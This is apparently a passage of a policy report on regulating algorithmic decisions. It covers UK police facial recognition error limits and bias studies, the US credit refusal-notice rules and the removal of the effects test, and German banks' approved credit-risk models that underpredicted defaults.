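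A better algorithm would reduce that burden. In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought one that police could use without significant differences between groups, and that operational testing would begin in early 2026. It isn't clear whether the new algorithm has replaced the old one. The inspectors were still reporting bias eleven months later, and Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* describes the Home Office's planned national face-matching system as still in development.

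### Live cameras and a limit of 1 in 1,000

Live facial recognition compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist, and officers nearby can stop a person within moments. Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, comes close to setting a performance standard for it. The guidance suggests that in most operations fewer than 1 in 1,000 passers-by who aren't on the watchlist should trigger an alert.

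The Met's false positive rate in 2024–25 was far lower than that, at 0.0003%, or about 1 in 330,000. Its cameras produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were correct, and led to 962 arrests, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office.

Much of the difference from the national database comes from the size of the watchlist. In the laboratory's test of the live system that Essex Police uses, the false alert rate was about 1 in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000 photos and 1 in 57,000 with 1,800. Both watchlists are tiny compared with the national database's 19 million custody photos.

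The Met's figures also show that the limit is undemanding. Ten false alerts at a rate of 0.0003% imply that the cameras scanned about 3.3 million faces. At the limit of 1 in 1,000, the Met could have issued about 3,300 false alerts, more than its 2,067 correct ones. A limit on the share of alerts that are wrong would reflect the harm more closely, because each false alert can lead to a stop. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom the Met's cameras wrongly identified, says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

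These are also the Met's own counts. The force said its fixed cameras in Croydon scanned almost half a million people with only one false alert. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* points out that it did not release the full evaluation with that claim. Misses are even harder to count, because a wanted person who walks past unrecognised leaves no record. Measuring them requires volunteers whose faces are on the watchlist.

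### Essex and the two studies

Essex Police began regular live deployments in August 2024 with an algorithm from Corsight. It could not safely have used the Met's threshold, because the Met uses a different company's algorithm, and the National Physical Laboratory warns that scores from different algorithms aren't directly comparable. A threshold of 0.6 on one system can produce very different errors from a threshold of 0.6 or 60 on another.

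Essex Police's equality assessment (2026) lists among its evidence two sets of American test results from July 2022, which the supplier provided during procurement. The campaign group Big Brother Watch accused the force of taking the company's claims at face value and deploying a system it hadn't tested, with 2.5 million faces scanned before the problems emerged. The force had reported some results of its own, including one incorrect alert from more than 383,000 match attempts, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. But a count of incorrect alerts doesn't measure whether the system finds some groups more readily than others.

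The force then commissioned that test. University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past its camera vans in Chelmsford, some of them on the watchlist. The system recognised about half of the people it should have. It was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others, and more likely to recognise men than women. False matches were very rare, but four of the six people it misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of all participants.

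The researchers judged that last result unlikely to be chance alone, but the evidence is borderline. If ethnicity made no difference, four or more of six misidentified people would be Black about 4% of the time. If one fewer had been Black, the figure would have been 17%. Six errors are too few to show much about bias in either direction.

Essex paused its deployments after receiving the Cambridge results. A more favourable study from the National Physical Laboratory arrived three months later. The laboratory had run the same algorithm on video of volunteers in London and found that, at a threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 89% of people on the watchlist. The differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

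The two studies disagree less than that suggests. Both found that the system was best at recognising Black men. In the laboratory's results, it recognised 94% of Black men and 86% of White men, a gap that could be real even though the sample was too small to rule out chance. The racial difference in false alerts could also be real, but there were too few alerts to rule out chance. At a threshold of 55, even with a watchlist of 180,000, only three volunteers triggered a false alert, and none of them was White. The studies disagree more about how many wanted people the system finds. The laboratory put it at 89%, and the other study at about half. The laboratory's video came from bright, sunny days, and its results ranged from 84% to 93% depending on the place and date.

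According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, the force then consulted Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser. He advised against a threshold below 50 without an exceptional need, or above 55, where the system would miss more offenders. Essex chose 55. The document also claims that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, which is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge researchers' remark about the four Black participants.

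The limit of 1 in 1,000 proved useful here. The laboratory judged a threshold of 50 unfair with a watchlist of 18,000, partly because the false alert rate for the worst-affected group exceeded that limit. The limit was loose, but applying it to each group separately made it considerably stricter.

Since resuming live facial recognition, Essex Police have carried out 22 deployments and 353,000 attempted matches, which produced 173 alerts and 57 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests no false matches*. The force counted no false matches, but at the laboratory's rate for a watchlist of 1,800, about six of the alerts should have been false. The laboratory's rate is based on the errors of three volunteers, so the difference may mean little, but an independent check of the 173 alerts would be more convincing than the force's count.

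### The regulator's audits

The ICO disclosed the Essex pause in one of its audits of police facial recognition. Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that the ICO audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) credits Essex and Leicestershire with some good practice.

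Across the five forces, though, the regulator found inconsistent compliance and said significant improvements were still needed. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reported that compliance was better for live cameras than for retrospective searches. This could be because live cameras have a numerical limit or because they operate in full view of the public. Retrospective searches have no such limit and happen out of public view, and their known bias is larger.

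The audits examine whether forces follow data protection law, so a force could adopt every audit recommendation and still use a threshold that returns innocent Black women far more often than innocent White men. In November 2026 the government announced plans for a law on police facial recognition, with an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) calls its proposals high-level. If the new body can set and enforce a limit on false matches for each group, police chiefs will no longer be able to drop the limit after a month on the grounds that searches return fewer names.

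## US consumer credit: explaining refusals and testing effects

British police chiefs could lower their match threshold again because no law limited the errors it produced. American lenders also choose a cut-off, the predicted risk above which they refuse a loan, but US law has regulated that decision since the 1970s. Two process rules require lenders to tell applicants why they were refused, and the companies that compile credit files to follow reasonable procedures to keep those files accurate. Until July 2026 a federal regulation also recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law by refusing one group more often than another without a good enough reason. The government removed that test without measuring what it had achieved.

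### From a credit file to a decision

Three national companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on what people borrow and whether they repay it. A scoring model turns each file into a number, such as the FICO score, which runs from 300 to 850. Many lenders then combine the file and the application in their own model, which estimates the applicant's probability of default.

The cut-off depends on what each mistake costs the lender. Suppose it earns $300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $3,000 on one that defaults. It breaks even at the default probability p where:

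$300 × (1 − p) = $3,000 × p, so p ≈ 9.1%

The lender will refuse applicants above about 9% and may charge more to those just below. A small error in a credit file therefore makes no difference to most people, but it can decide the outcome for applicants near the cutoff. Some loan officers can override the result.

### What a refusal notice must contain

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, the lender must give the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. Saying only that the applicant missed the qualifying score isn't specific enough. When the refusal relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose the score, the main factors behind it, the name of the company that supplied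 the report, and the applicant's right to get a free copy and dispute errors.

A traditional scorecard awards points for each factor, so a lender can find the reasons for a refusal by subtracting the applicant's points on each factor from those of a comparison group. The lender has to choose the group, and the official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one method. In this invented example, the pass mark is 160 points and the applicant scores 125.

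| Factor | Applicant | Average of applicants who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances relative to limits | 40 | 52 | 70 |
| Age of oldest account | 25 | 45 | 48 |
| Payment record | 60 | 64 | 80 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, the applicant falls furthest short on the age of the oldest account, by 20 points. The largest shortfall compared with all applicants is 30 points, on card balances. Two honest lenders could therefore give the same person different main reasons for refusal. The choice of comparison group matters to the applicant, who can pay down a card but can't make an account older.

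Machine-learning models don't award separate points, because the effect of one factor depends on the others. Lenders often use Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Suppose a short credit history alone raises an applicant's default risk by 2 percentage points, high card balances alone raise it by 3, and the two together raise it by 9. History adds 2 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. Balances get a value of 5, so the notice would list them first. But Shapley values divide a prediction among factors and don't measure how much changing one of them would help. Paying off the cards would cut this applicant's added risk by 7 points, from 9 to 2.

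The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes and enforces Regulation B for most lenders, said in a 2022 circular that a lender can't excuse a vague notice by saying its model is too complex to explain. This gives lenders a reason to avoid models they can't interpret, which may be the rule's biggest effect on algorithms, but the rule doesn't limit how often lenders' models are wrong.

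There is little direct evidence that refusal notices change what happens to applicants. The closest good experiment is about credit scores. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) studied more than 400,000 student loan borrowers, some of whom received messages saying they could view their score. Those borrowers made fewer late payments and their scores rose slightly. This suggests that information about credit can change behaviour, but the borrowers had not just been refused a loan, and the messages didn't list reasons for a decision.

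### Reasonable procedures and measured errors

A refusal notice can also lead someone to find a mistake in their credit file. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires credit reporting companies to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". An error alone does not break this rule, so someone who sues over one generally also has to show that the company's procedures were unreasonable.

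The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) measured the errors in a study it reported to Congress in December 2012. Researchers helped 1,001 people go through their files at all three companies and dispute anything that looked wrong. They then had the corrected files rescored:

- 26% of participants found at least one potentially important error.
- 21% got a company to change a file after a dispute.
- 13% saw their credit score change.
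- 5% moved into a better risk category, so the original file could have cost them a higher interest rate or a refusal.

The last figure is the most useful because it counts errors large enough to affect a decision. About 200 million Americans had credit files, so 5% would be some 10 million people. The study could overcount errors, since a company may delete a true entry that it can't verify in time. It could also undercount them, since a company may wrongly reject a dispute. In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 participants who had unresolved disputes, and nearly 70% still believed that at least some of the disputed information was wrong.

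More recent figures look worse but are less reliable. In a 2024 project by Consumer Reports and WorkMoney, two consumer organisations, 44% of volunteers reported an error in their credit reports and 27% reported a serious one. People who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, and nobody checked the reported errors through the dispute process. Whether accuracy has changed since 2012 is therefore unclear from these figures, but there is no sign in them that the problem has gone away.

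The credit reporting companies have little motive to fix errors in their files, because their main customers are lenders and the person with the faulty file cannot take their business elsewhere. In a 2015 settlement with state attorneys general, the companies agreed to stop listing court records that lacked enough identifying details to match them reliably to a person. Civil judgments couldn't meet that requirement, and in 2017 the companies removed all of them, along with about half of tax liens. This shows that a precise process rule can force a visible change where a general duty of reasonableness had not, though it doesn't show how many of the deleted records were wrong.

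The accuracy duty also does little about missing information. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income borrowers, mainly because their files contain less information. They estimated that making the scores equally precise would cut gaps in mortgage approval by about half. A lender can refuse a creditworthy person with a thin file even when every entry in the file is correct and the lender explains the refusal correctly.

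### How the effects test worked

The effects test applied the idea of disparate impact to lending, so it looked at who was refused. Regulation B had recognised it since 1977, and the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that removed it, sets out the old text. The test had three steps:

1. The person challenging a practice showed that it fell disproportionately on a group protected by the Act.
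2. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need.
3. The practice could still be unlawful if the lender could reasonably have met that need as well by means with a smaller disparity.

For example, a minimum income for a credit line may exclude more women than men. The lender could defend the minimum by showing that income predicts repayment of that size of credit, but this defense would probably fail if a lower minimum, or a measure of existing debts, predicted repayment equally well.

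The test used an outcome metric but set no fixed pass mark. Lenders often measured disparity with the impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the highest approval rate of any group, and some borrowed the four-fifths rule of thumb from hiring. A low ratio only started the inquiry, and the standard was that a lender had to do as well as the best workable alternative. This standard is demanding in principle, because it rises as methods improve, even without new regulation. It is also hard to enforce, because somebody has to build the alternative.

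### Searching for a less discriminatory model

For an algorithm, the lender can carry out the search by training many versions of the model. It can drop or replace a variable, change the settings, or add a penalty for disparity to the quantity that the computer minimises:

total = prediction error + λ × disparity

Raising λ trades more accuracy for a smaller gap. The lender uses race to compare versions of the model, but the finished model doesn't take race as an input. Regulation B bars most lenders outside the mortgage market from asking applicants their race, so these lenders usually estimate it from surnames and addresses.

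The invented results below show what such a search might find. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a borrower who defaults than to one who repays, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.780 | 60% | 42% | 0.70 |
| A | 0.780 | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
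| B | 0.776 | 59% | 49% | 0.83 |
| C | 0.740 | 58% | 55% | 0.95 |

The lender has no good reason to prefer the current model to A. Model C makes noticeably worse predictions, so the lender could argue that it doesn't meet the business need. Model B is harder to judge because its loss of 0.004 might disappear when the lender tests both models on next year's loans, and because the old rule didn't specify how much accuracy a lender had to give up.

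Models like A are plausible because many different models can predict about equally well. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that lenders therefore have a duty to look for less discriminatory ones. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that either finds a fairer model within set limits on error or proves that none exists. The proof covers only linear models, which add up weighted factors, so a more complex alternative could still exist.

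Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, explain why a formula alone cannot define such an algorithm. An alternative that looks better on past data may not be better on new applicants, so they conclude that the legal definition must include a judgment of what is reasonable. They also found mathematical and computational limits on the search for alternatives, but these are weak enough that firms can still search usefully.

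The dispute over Upstart, an online lending platform, shows how hard that judgment is. Upstart's model considered where applicants had studied. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, calculated that a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay nearly $3,500 more over a five-year loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart agreed to let Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, examine its model, and the firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024. The firm found no variables acting as close stand-ins for race, but it found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants. It identified alternative models with smaller disparities. Upstart disputed that they were accurate enough, and the two sides had not agreed when the monitorship ended.

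So even a cooperative lender and an expert monitor with access to the model couldn't settle how much accuracy the lender should give up. A borrower who sued would have started with far less information.

Upstart's own earlier results, which the CFPB published in 2019, show why a better model may not satisfy the test. Compared with a traditional model, Upstart's approved 27% more applicants and charged 16% less interest on average. Approvals rose by 23% to 29% in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. That is a large benefit if the company's simulation was right, but it left the disparity almost unchanged. Because every group gained by a similar proportion, the ratio between any two groups' approval rates could have changed by only about 5% (1.23 ÷ 1.29 ≈ 0.95).

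### Human and algorithmic lending

A gap in approval or price doesn't prove discrimination, because applicants' finances differ too. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) separates the two by using the fees that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies, charge to take on the default risk of the loans they buy. The fee depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. When two borrowers fall in the same bands on both measures, the lender pays the same fee, so default risk can't explain why one borrower is charged a higher rate.

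Black and Latino borrowers paid more, by over $450 million a year across Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans and those insured by the Federal Housing Administration, according to the published study. Online lenders' gaps were similar to other lenders' on the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans, but smaller on some of the federally insured ones. People still quote the stronger results of a 2019 draft, which reported extra interest of 0.079 percentage points on home purchases and 0.036 on refinancing, with a gap 40% smaller at online lenders. On a $300,000 purchase loan, 0.079 points is about $237 a year.

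A mortgage also has upfront charges, and borrowers can pay "discount points" to lower their rate. Bhutta and Hizmo (2021), in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, used data on rates, points and fees for federally insured loans. They found the same kind of gap in interest rates, but differences in points offset it. Black, Hispanic and White borrowers were offered the same combinations of rates and points but chose different ones. This is a serious objection to using interest rates alone to compare the prices that groups pay.

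The evidence on approvals suggests that discrimination by people plays a modest role. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) compared lenders' decisions with recommendations from automated underwriting systems that don't consider race. Observable risk factors explained most of the racial difference in refusals, leaving gaps of 1 to 2 percentage points, and factors missing from the data explained at least part of those gaps. Discrimination can also happen before anyone applies. For *Discrimination in mortgage lending* (Hanson and colleagues, 2016), researchers emailed loan officers under names suggesting different races. A name suggesting the sender was Black reduced the chance of a reply by the same amount as having a credit score 71 points lower.

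An algorithm would answer every email, but its decisions would also reflect differences in income, debt and credit history, which the mortgage approval study treats as legitimate explanations. Under the effects test, it mattered whether the lender could have predicted repayment as well while refusing fewer people from the group that fared worst. These studies mostly don't examine that.

### Why the CFPB removed the test

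In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". That November, the CFPB proposed removing the effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged on 22 April 2026. Since 21 July, Regulation B has stated that the Act doesn't provide for the test. The regulation still prohibits lenders from using a neutral factor as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic, but only when they intend to advantage or disadvantage people based on that characteristic.

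The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims under laws that refer to the consequences of an action. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, but the credit law has no such phrase. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied only on congressional committee reports, and the CFPB says those can't override the text.

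Critics reply that the Act's text does cover discriminatory effects. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it wrote the Act. Congress also rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the Act to intentional discrimination. Other opponents noted that the Act requires courts setting punitive damages to consider how far a violation was intentional, which seems to assume that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB answers that there are degrees of intent, including reckless disregard.

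The most awkward precedent for the CFPB is a 2015 Supreme Court ruling on the Fair Housing Act. The Court held that the part of the Act covering home loans allows disparate impact claims, even though it has no effects language either. The CFPB argues that this part differs from the credit law because it includes an exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal. The CFPB's reading of the credit law may well win. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, expects the question to reach the Supreme Court and says the conservative majority could agree that the credit law lacks the necessary language.

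The policy argument is weaker. The CFPB worries that the test deters lenders from trying new methods and pushes them to balance outcomes by race, which could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Lenders do have to examine racial outcomes to search for a fairer model. But opponents complained that the proposal gave no examples of lenders improperly using race to avoid liability. A lender could also choose model A in the table above without treating any two applicants differently because of race.

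### What survives

Mortgage lenders still face the effects test under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home equity loans. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate impact regulation, but the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* notes that this wouldn't undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision. For cards, car loans and personal loans, protection now comes mainly from the states. The center lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that unequal effects may still be illegal there. The duty to give reasons for a refusal is unchanged.

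Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair lending examinations. The FTC ended its disparate impact enforcement in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

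Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington in May, along with another non-profit and two companies that test lending models. They didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case continues, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the second suit on 29 October.

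### Did the test work?

If the test had been restraining lenders, disparities should grow after its removal. July 2026 is a poor dividing line for measuring that change, because the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement by that spring, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Lenders had also known since the 2025 executive order which way policy was moving, and they know that a court or a later administration could bring the test back. Many will keep one national model that satisfies the strictest states. If disparities stay the same, the federal test may have done little, or state law may be having the same effect.

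Federal rules also no longer apply the effects test to cards, car loans and personal loans, where lenders mostly can't ask applicants about race. Mortgage lenders record race and report it to the government, but the test still applies to mortgages. Researchers could estimate the race of applicants for the loans no longer covered, and compare states that have their own effects test with states that don't. They could also look for lenders that run different models in different states.

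The two testing companies in the Washington lawsuit, BLDS and SolasAI, say they have already lost work as lenders respond to the new rule. They have an interest in saying so, but we would also expect them to lose work if lenders had been testing partly because the law required it. The loss of work doesn't show that the testing had reduced disparities.

The CFPB accepted that without the effects test some people may be more likely to be refused credit or to pay more for it. It said it lacked the data to estimate how many, and that other laws would limit the harm. A commenter suggested using the government's own examination and settlement records. The CFPB declined, partly because settlements are an unknown share of all cases and often involve no admission of wrongdoing. Those are fair objections to calculating a national total from settlements, but they also mean that after almost 50 years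 of the effects test, the CFPB had no estimate of how many people the test had helped to get a loan.

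## Bank credit-risk models: approved procedures and actual defaults

Banks' credit-risk models are much easier to check than the effects test was. A model gives each borrower a probability of defaulting within a year, and a year later anyone with the records can count the defaults. Fair-lending tests examine whom such models refuse, but banks also use the models, if a supervisor approves, to calculate how much capital they need. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compared the predictions with actual defaults in Germany. Supervisors had examined the models before approving them, but the models predicted too few defaults in every year studied. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they had reported as safer.

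### How a prediction sets a bank's capital

A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Deposit insurance and the hope of a bailout encourage banks to hold too little of it. The Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, therefore set a minimum:

capital = loan × risk weight × 8%

Under the original 1988 rules, an ordinary company loan had a risk weight of 100%, so an unsecured loan of €1 million needed €80,000 of capital however likely the borrower was to default. Banks could earn more by lending to riskier borrowers without holding more capital. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. A company with a 0.38% chance of default, the median in the German data, then had a risk weight of about 65%, and the same loan needed only about €52,000 of capital.

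The formula sets sensible capital requirements when default predictions are accurate, but lower predictions reduce the requirements even if the predictions are wrong. The reduction is greatest for the safest borrowers, because the risk weight changes fastest when the default probability is close to zero.

### What supervisors approved

German banks had to go through a long procedure before they could use a model for this purpose:

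1. The bank submitted a plan listing its loan portfolios and when it would move each one to the new approach, within about five years.
2. For each portfolio, it showed that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring and managing risk.
3. Supervisors examined the model and withheld approval until they were satisfied.
4. The whole portfolio then moved permanently, so the bank could not pick out favourable loans.
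5. The bank validated the model every year and had to adjust it if its predictions were inconsistent with actual defaults.

This combines authorization with a management-based rule. The last step used an outcome metric but had no fixed limit on how far predictions could fall short. Supervisors also had a lot to examine, because many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters.

American supervisors had similar expectations for bank models in general. Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, called for a model inventory, independent validation and thorough documentation. In April 2026 the agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

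The new text keeps most of the ideas in softer language. It describes an inventory as common industry practice and documentation as helpful. It still says that objective experts should challenge a model and that validation should generally come before first use, though an urgent business need can justify using the model sooner. Banks should also compare a model's outputs with what happened and judge the results by performance thresholds they set themselves.

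In the biggest change, the agencies now state that failing to follow the guidance will not bring supervisory criticism. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance is therefore closer to professional advice than to a process rule. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving, so banks must work out their own controls for them. The agencies withdrew a 1997 examination guide for credit scoring models at the same time, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

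### The traffic-light test

Banks face a much more precise check on the models they use for trading losses. Each day the model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. Over 250 days, roughly a year, an accurate model should therefore produce 2.5 exceedances on average:

250 × 0.01 = 2.5

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* assigns a bank to a green, amber or red zone according to the number of days on which its losses exceeded its model's estimate. The zone determines a multiplier that the bank applies to its modelled risk when it calculates capital. The probabilities below come from the Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*. The last column describes a model that underestimates losses so badly that they exceed its estimate on 3% of days.

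| Exceedances in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance of at least this many with an accurate model | Chance of at least this many with the bad model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Green | 1.50 | 24% | 94% |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 | 11% | 87% |
| 10 | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 22% |

Four exceedances trigger no penalty, because an accurate model will produce at least that many about one year in four. A fifth exceedance raises the multiplier by 13%. At ten, the multiplier is a third higher than with four or fewer, and the supervisor may stop the bank from using the model.

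No single limit would work well. A limit of five would wrongly fail 11% of accurate models and still pass 13% of the inaccurate ones. A limit of ten would almost never fail an accurate model but would pass 78% of the inaccurate ones. The Committee therefore rejected a single limit and made the penalty increase with the evidence that a model was inaccurate.

This is a fairly well-designed performance standard. The bank chooses how to build its model, and inflating the loss estimate to avoid exceedances would increase its capital requirement. But the test needs 250 results a year, and a credit model that predicts defaults over the next 12 months gets only one result per borrower per year.

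### Predicted and actual defaults in Germany

Behn, Haselmann and Vig used the German central bank's credit register, which covers loans of at least €1.5 million. The register records each bank's estimate of a borrower's default probability and whether the borrower later defaulted. Of the 1,603 banks in the data, only 45 large ones adopted the model-based approach.

Supervisors approved models one portfolio at a time, so during the changeover these 45 banks had loans both in approved portfolios and in portfolios still awaiting approval. The banks reported default predictions for all of these loans, but a lower prediction reduced the capital a bank had to hold only if the portfolio was approved. The figures below compare the predictions with defaults over the following four quarters.

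| Year of prediction | Approved: predicted | Approved: actual | Awaiting approval: predicted | Awaiting approval: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.5% | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 2009 | 1.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 2010 | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| 2011 | 1.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 2012 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The approved models predicted too few defaults throughout a downturn and a recovery, so a recession alone doesn't explain the error. The same banks' default predictions for the other loans were about right in the first year and slightly too high after that.

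The two groups might have contained different kinds of borrower, so the researchers also looked at companies that had both kinds of loan in the same year. For example, a manufacturer might borrow from two banks, one with an approved model for such loans and one still waiting for approval. Both banks are estimating the chance that the same company will default, so their predictions should be similar. But the predictions were 22% to 29% lower where they affected capital. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for differences between banks in each year.

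Behn and colleagues estimated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the approved loans by 76%, from €45.6 billion to €80.3 billion. About 70% of the shortfall came from the loans with the lowest predicted default rates. Those predictions averaged 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted.

That total is a rough estimate, because even honest errors would place many borrowers whose risk was underestimated in the group with the lowest predictions. But honest errors should also make the highest predictions too high, and defaults in the group with the highest predictions were still 1.2 times the prediction. The comparison of loans to the same company is stronger evidence, and it supports the same conclusion.

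### Did the banks know?

The banks charged an average interest rate of 8.8% on the approved loans and 7.9% on the others. For the same company in the same year, the difference was 1 to 2 percentage points. A bank that thought a borrower was safer would have little reason to charge it a higher rate, so the pricing suggests that banks knew about risks missing from their reported predictions.

This evidence is less solid than the default figures. The register doesn't contain interest rates, so the researchers inferred them from repayment patterns and company accounts. The same-company comparison also uses only 1,677 observations. Higher rates could instead compensate a bank for loans that tend to default together, but this is less likely because approved loans defaulted more often in both good and bad years.

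Another innocent explanation is that companies borrow from whichever bank rates them most favourably, which would make that bank's default predictions too low even if nobody tried to save capital. This probably happened to some extent, but it doesn't explain why that bank would charge more. Underprediction was also worse at banks with less spare capital, which had more to gain from it.

Banks underpredicted defaults mainly on new loans. Among loans under the model-based approach, they underpredicted defaults by 0.8 to 1 percentage point more on those made in the year after the reform than on those made in the year before. The researchers found no sign that banks simply lowered their risk estimates for existing borrowers after approval, and they don't accuse the banks of fraud. A bank couldn't change an approved model without permission, but loan officers could leave out unfavourable information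 that required judgment, such as doubts about a company's management.

Supervisors were poorly placed to notice the problem. They assessed models one at a time, so they had few defaults for judging each model, and they couldn't see what interest the banks charged. As with Volkswagen, outside researchers found the problem by measuring performance in use.

The study covers one country over five years, although the researchers cite three other studies that confirm the result in different settings. Approval may still have been useful, since the approved models were better than the unapproved ones at predicting which borrowers would default, as one would expect if supervisors held back the weaker models. The approved models ranked borrowers well but underestimated the overall level of risk, on which capital requirements depend.

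### Floors and the banks' objection

Regulators responded by limiting how far a bank's own models can lower its capital requirement. The final Basel III package of 2017 raised the minimum default probability that a bank may enter for a borrower and restricted the methods it may use to estimate risk. It also created an "output floor", which stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard formulas produce. If those formulas require €100 million of capital and the bank's models require €50 million, the bank needs €72.5 million. The European Central Bank separately began a review of internal models in 2017 that included more than 200 on-site examinations.

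In March 2026 the US banking agencies proposed to go further and remove the model-based "advanced approaches" altogether, according to the Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). Orrick (2026) reported that the change would apply to banks with at least $700 billion in assets. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported for Reuters that the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision expected a final vote by the end of December.

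Banks object that crude limits ignore information. A bank whose borrowers are safe needs the same €72.5 million as one whose model is wrong. It also has a reason to replace some of its safe loans with riskier ones, because the riskier loans may need no extra capital until the models' total reaches the floor. Models were supposed to solve this problem with the 1988 rules.

The objection is reasonable, because the German models contained useful information about which borrowers were riskier. Regulators could keep that information by scaling up predictions that prove too low, much as the traffic-light test does for trading losses. But a single multiplier would have corrected the German figures badly, because the error was far larger for the safest borrowers than for the riskiest. Another compromise is to make the standard formulas more detailed. The American replacement would be much more detailed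 than the existing standard approach, according to the law firm Covington's *Banking agencies propose wide ranging capital reforms* (2026).

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025), in *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, favour simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total assets, regardless of risk. In their earlier study, they also doubted that models designed by supervisors would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those too. They did not measure whether the benefits of model-based rules, such as extra lending and capital better matched to each loan, outweighed the loss of safety.

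### Why backtests fail when they matter most

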